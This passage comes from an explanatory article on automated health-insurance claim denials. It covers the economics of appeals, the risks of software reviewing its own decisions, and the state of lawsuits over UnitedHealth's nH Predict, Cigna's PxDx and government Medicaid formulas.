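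The tools that Mello and colleagues describe can reduce the work of an appeal from hours to minutes. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 80% of appealed denials in 2024, so a vendor's claim that 80% of its users' appeals succeed wouldn't show that its tool helps them win. To find out whether a tool improves the odds, someone would have to offer it to a random half of the people who had already decided to appeal. The tool's greater benefit may be that more people appeal, which a success rate doesn't measure.

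More appeals would change how much an insurer saves by denying a claim. Suppose an insurer denies claims for a $350 blood test and reverses half of the denials that patients appeal. The table shows its average saving per denial at different costs of handling an appeal.

| Share of denials that patients appeal | Saving if an appeal costs $300 to handle | Saving if it costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $326 | $341 |
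| 60% | $65 | $242 |
| 100% | −$125 | $170 |

If people decide the appeals, denying this test stops being profitable once about 74% of patients appeal. Appeals at that rate would discourage correct denials as well as careless ones. If everyone appealed and every appeal failed, each denial would save the insurer only $50. Insurers would then have a strong reason to let software decide appeals, since that would restore most of the savings. Patients who still write their own letters could end up worse off if reviewers get used to polished ones.

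### When software decides the appeals

Insurers and agencies can also use software to sort appeals. A model that predicts which denials a reviewer will reverse could move those cases to the front of the queue or let the insurer approve them the same day. The insurer could also use the model to concede only to patients who seem likely to keep fighting. Even a model used in good faith learns only from past appeals, so it may misjudge the cases of people who rarely appeal.

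Letting software decide the appeal is riskier, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly denies 45 of 900 valid claims and all 45 claimants appeal. A second system that also wrongly denies 5% of valid claims, but whose errors are unrelated to the first system's, would uphold only about two of these denials. The original model would probably uphold nearly all of them if it read the same files again. If a second vendor's product decided the appeals, the number upheld might fall between these two, especially if both products use the same underlying language model.

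A deployer can measure this overlap by running the second system on files the first is known to have decided wrongly. If it upholds 30 of the 45 mistaken denials, the appeal catches only a third of the mistakes, however accurate the second system is on ordinary files.

If the patient's clinic sends the missing form, the original model can probably approve the claim correctly, but more documents may not help if the model misread the policy. A deployer could therefore let software approve appeals but never reject them, and give the rest to a person who hasn't seen the software's recommendation. Europe's right to human intervention under Article 22 supports this approach, as does *Goldberg*'s rule that nobody should review a decision they took part in making. The Court was writing about officials, but the reason for the rule applies at least as well to a model that will read the same file in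 the same way.

When a reviewer finds that the software misapplied a rule, the deployer should also look for other denials with the same fault and reopen them, whether or not anyone appealed them. If this had been routine, one successful appeal could have led to the correction of every payment request affected by the taxpayer-number fault in the inspector general's 2022 study.

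## Challenging automated denials in court

An appeal usually corrects one denial, whereas a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, could correct thousands. It can also force an insurer to hand over records that claimants never see during an appeal. But claimants must overcome several obstacles before a judge considers whether the software makes too many mistakes. The suits against private insurers described here are still some way from trial.

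### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

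NaviHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying. Their evidence includes NaviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

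The alleged 90% error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% figure is based on very few of the denials. The 0.2% looks low compared with the 18% appeal rate the inspector general found for refused nursing admissions, although patients may appeal less often when an insurer ends a stay that has already begun.

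The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported that UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors make coverage decisions. According to a sworn statement in the case, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. If so, the tool can't have caused naviHealth's very high denial rates for those facilities.

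Both sides could be partly right, because a medical director might sign every decision to end a stay and still follow the forecast nearly every time. The court would then have to decide how much independent judgement the insurer had promised.

### Showing that software caused the denial

A denial letter may not mention software, and a claimant can't easily find out what the insurer used. The UnitedHealth and Cigna suits both followed investigations by journalists who had obtained internal documents.

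In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to split *discovery*, the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence. The first part would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and the company would then have asked for judgment. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2025). If she had agreed, UnitedHealth might have ended the case by producing physicians' signatures on a few files, before the plaintiffs saw how it handled other patients' files.

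A claimant also needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Lokken's family has a clear injury because it paid for his care. People whose insurer used a bad tool but approved their claim would find it harder to show one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared only first and last names and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the false match, because the bureau had sent only their reports to other businesses. By the same logic, evidence that a claims model is unreliable doesn't give every member of a health plan a right to damages.

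### Finishing the appeals first

Medicare patients generally have to exhaust their appeals before they can sue over benefits. In Medicare Advantage, that means appealing to the insurer, an independent reviewer, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. Few people in a nursing home can manage this, and a patient who wins an early appeal has no denial to take further, even if the insurer sends a new notice the following week.

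UnitedHealth argued in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the plaintiffs hadn't exhausted their appeals before suing, as required, and that calling appeals futile didn't excuse them. It also argued that even if they had exhausted their appeals, the proper defendant would be the secretary of health and human services, which would mean patients had to sue the government over a private insurer's decision.

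Judge John Tunheim agreed in February 2025 that the requirement to finish appeals before suing applied and that no plaintiff had met it. He waived it because he found that the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. *Mathews v. Eldridge* is a precedent for such waivers. George Eldridge hadn't finished his appeals either, but the Supreme Court let him sue because he was challenging the procedure, and a later hearing couldn't undo the harm of losing his benefits in the meantime.

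Other courts may not follow Tunheim. Humana, which faces a similar suit in Kentucky, argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that his waiver would be reversible error in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Kentucky. So patients with the same forecast could have different rights to sue depending on where they live.

### The claims that federal law leaves

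*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* lists the seven state-law claims that the Minnesota plaintiffs brought. Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of them, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because the Medicare Act preempts them. It kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing.

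These two survived because UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, the document that describes a member's plan, promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and didn't mention AI. The judge, quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), reasoned that he would only have to compare the company's conduct with its own documents. When UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider, he declined but confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of those documents.

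Plaintiffs who argued that the forecasts were too short, or that the insurer demanded too much evidence before paying for another week, would be asking a court to use state law to regulate what Medicare already regulates. Preemption is therefore most likely to eliminate the claims that bear most directly on the trade-off between the two errors.

A right that depends on an insurer's promise also may not last, because the insurer could try to add software to next year's description of who decides, although CMS controls much of the template for these documents. Even if it succeeded, Medicare would still require a qualified professional to review medical denials, but patients would have to rely on CMS to enforce that rule.

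Workers with employer plans face a different federal barrier, because ERISA displaces most state-law claims by people seeking benefits from their plan. In December 2025, a federal appeals court applied this rule to an Ohio man's claims against UnitedHealth, in a case that didn't involve AI (Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Axes Reimbursement Suit on ERISA Preemption Grounds* (2025)). A worker who wins under ERISA can generally recover the unpaid benefit and perhaps legal fees, but not compensation for months of pain. This limit is equivalent to a fine of zero in the earlier calculation of what an insurer gains from a wrongful denial.

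### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In March 2026, Elkins ruled on seven categories of the plaintiffs' document requests (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The table shows the main results.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims review | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since 2017, and documents analyzing or discussing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |
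| The tool | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Projected savings on post-hospital care, and records of buying naviHealth to handle those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-hospital claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
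| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline records for medical directors and others who recommend post-hospital care | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records and members of the company's AI Review Board | Nothing |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using the tool. Elkins disagreed because the plaintiffs need to compare its practices before and after that date, and she cited the 2024 Senate report on rising denial rates. The company later got an extra month, until April 29, partly because some records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

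The refusals follow from the surviving claims. To show a broken promise, the plaintiffs need evidence of who made the coverage decisions. They don't need to prove that the tool made errors, such as forecasting 17 days for a patient who needed 25. Without the data and rules, their experts can't rerun nH Predict or measure its errors directly. But they may still learn something about its accuracy, because the documents "analyzing or discussing" the tool would include any internal study of its mistakes.

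### Turning individual denials into a class

Few lawyers can afford to litigate one nursing stay for three years, so most of these cases depend on whether a judge certifies a class. The Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) requires a common question whose answer helps resolve every class member's claim at once. Whether software replaced the promised physicians might qualify, but whether a particular patient still needed skilled care on day 20 doesn't, because the answer depends on that patient's file. Like preemption, the class action rules therefore lead plaintiffs to challenge how the insurer decided rather than whether its decision was right.

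Sampling can sometimes help. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let meat-plant workers use a sample to estimate how long they spent putting on protective gear. A re-review of 500 randomly chosen denials could similarly show, for example, that about 30% of all denials were wrong. A court would still have to decide whom to pay, because the sample wouldn't identify which of the other patients had been wrongly denied.

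The *Lokken* plaintiffs must also identify the members of their class, and for that they will need records showing whose stays nH Predict actually influenced. In March 2026 another judge of the same Minnesota court refused to certify a class of patients who had sued UMR, a UnitedHealth unit, over HIV-prevention care. The patients' expert had used claims data to guess why doctors had ordered certain tests, and the judge didn't consider this method rigorous enough (Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026)). MiDAS claimants in Michigan also failed to get a class certified, although the same software had processed all of their cases.

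### What a broken promise is worth

Even if UnitedHealth did let software decide, a patient might have lost nothing, because a physician who read the file could have ended the stay on the same day. To claim the cost of further care, the patient would have to show that a physician would have continued it, which requires the individual review that a class action is meant to avoid.

The plaintiffs have proposed a second measure, the "price premium". They argue that members paid for a plan in which physicians make the decisions and got one that was worth less. The invented figures below show how the two measures differ, for a plan with 100,000 members who each pay $240 a year:

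| Measure of damages | What the plaintiffs must show | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lost care | That physicians would have continued 300 of 1,000 stays, each worth another $6,000 | $1.8 million |
| Price premium | That the plan was worth 5% less to every member | $1.2 million a year |

Under the price premium theory, every paying member has a financial loss, which helps with both standing and class certification. But many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium to their plan, because the government's payments cover the full cost.

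In March 2026, the plaintiffs asked for every bid UnitedHealth had submitted to CMS since 2017. Insurers use these bids to propose what a plan will cost, which CMS reviews and approves. UnitedHealth replied that the plaintiffs were now claiming it had misled CMS into approving inflated rates. In August, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), asking to add a defense based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars common-law claims that challenge rates a regulator has approved.

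The plaintiffs objected that this came far too late. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says they disclosed the price-premium theory in July 2024, and that UnitedHealth waited almost three months to file its motion even after it identified the defense. They also cited an earlier case before Tunheim, in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that hadn't told the regulator about the disputed practice. Disclosure could become the main issue here too, because if UnitedHealth never told CMS how it used nH Predict, it is hard to argue that CMS approved a price for that use.

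Elkins allowed the defense on September 1, 2026, without deciding whether it will succeed. She also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, sets out the last full timetable. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification, and UnitedHealth has until March 4, 2027 to oppose it. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on September 18, so some of these dates have probably changed. Even on the May timetable, a trial would start more than five years after Lokken's insurer stopped paying.

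### The Cigna and Humana cases

Two class actions concern PxDx, a system that Cigna doctors allegedly used to sign denials in batches. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in California in July 2023, and *Snyder v. The Cigna Group* followed in Connecticut that November.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the California case and let the rest continue, including the plaintiffs' argument that Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity and that PxDx didn't provide such a decision. Although this case arises under ERISA and *Lokken* under Medicare, both now rely heavily on the wording in the insurer's documents about who decides.

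Georgetown Law's docket for *Kisting-Leung* lists an order of dismissal on August 13, 2026, one day after the parties' joint filing. The case continued, and on August 24 the remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, agreed on a new timetable with Cigna. The dismissal therefore presumably covered one or more of the earlier plaintiffs. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, is no longer an active plaintiff.

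The court's April *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to ask for certification, with the last brief due on February 24, 2027. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed moving these dates to October 29 and March 15 and keeping the trial date of November 30, 2027.

The two Cigna cases share much of their discovery. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, using the same search terms as in the Connecticut case, and its witnesses testify only once for both. A class action may be better suited to challenging PxDx than nH Predict. PxDx flags individual claims for denial, so Cigna's records should show whom it affected, whereas nH Predict's forecast might influence a medical director a lot in one coverage decision and hardly at all in another.

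Humana also used nH Predict, and patients sued the company in Kentucky in December 2023. That case has also reached discovery. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from July describes a joint request for 16 more weeks, after the two sides agreed on which documents Humana would produce. The plaintiffs hadn't yet asked for class certification.

### When the formula belongs to the government

People who challenge public programs can rely on due process, which is a big advantage. Under the *Mathews* test, judges weigh the risk of a wrong decision, so they have a reason to look at how the formula works. But states are largely immune from damages in federal court, so claimants who win usually get a better process but no money for past harm.

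The clearest example is Idaho, where the state's Medicaid program started using a new formula in 2011 to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, but the plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* obtained it and had experts examine it. The experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, then built the formula on the rest.

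In 2016 a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. He also faulted the notices for not explaining why a budget had changed. The state settled, agreeing to develop a new method and to keep budgets at earlier, higher levels until the method was ready. This case came closest to a court auditing a decision system, which was possible only because the plaintiffs got the kind of technical material that Elkins refused to order in *Lokken*.

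In Arkansas, the courts found fault mainly with the state's procedure. In 2016, the state stopped relying on nurses to judge how many hours of home care disabled people needed and began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups. It cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* that the state's notices didn't adequately explain such cuts, and ordered better ones.

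Testimony in a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, showed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and left out diabetes problems that should have counted. But in 2018 the judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the new rule. The state could in principle have fixed that by giving proper notice, without correcting the formula.

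In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that Tennessee had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the Constitution. The state decided who qualified for Medicaid using a system that Deloitte and other contractors had built for more than $400 million. The system sometimes failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong household or didn't consider every category under which they might qualify. The state also denied some people a fair hearing when they objected. Crenshaw wrote that getting coverage shouldn't take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". His ruling gave the class grounds to demand repairs but no compensation.

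### Do private suits ever test the error rate?

So far, suits against private insurers have mostly been about who made the decision and what the insurer had promised, while suits against public agencies can also be about whether the formula works. An insurer whose physicians carefully applied a very strict threshold would probably defeat a contract claim like the one in *Lokken*, even if it wrongly denied far more people than a lenient insurer that let software decide.

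*Wit v. United Behavioral Health* is the strongest counterexample. In 2019, after a trial, a California judge found that another UnitedHealth unit had used guidelines for mental health and addiction treatment that were stricter than generally accepted medical standards, and that its financial interests had influenced them. He later ordered the company to reprocess about 67,000 claims. This private suit was about the substance of the criteria, and it came close to a challenge to how high the insurer had set its threshold. But an appeals court overturned much of the result, including the reprocessing order, partly because the plans hadn't promised to cover everything that accepted standards would support.

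People can also challenge automated decisions under discrimination law. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's claims software subjects them to more delay and paperwork than white homeowners. An Illinois federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2023. To win, the plaintiffs will have to compare outcomes between groups, so the court will have to examine how the system performs. But an insurer could still win such a case with a high error rate if the rate was equally high for all groups.

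Error rates may still enter the contract cases indirectly. If the *Lokken* plaintiffs pursue the price premium, their experts will have to estimate how much less a plan is worth when software makes the decisions. They could plausibly do this by measuring how many more mistakes the software makes, and UnitedHealth could respond with evidence that it makes fewer. The contrast with public programs is also weaker than it appears, since the Arkansas cases were decided on notice and rulemaking. Winmill did evaluate a formula, but he didn't say what share of wrong budgets would be acceptable.

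A newer suit concerns the opposite error, false approvals. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire UnitedHealth to run the plans, so false approvals cost them money. They can also afford to litigate over many claims at once, which few patients can. If suits like this succeed more often than suits by patients, insurers will have a reason to raise their thresholds for approval, and a court that hears only the employers' side won't see the resulting false denials.
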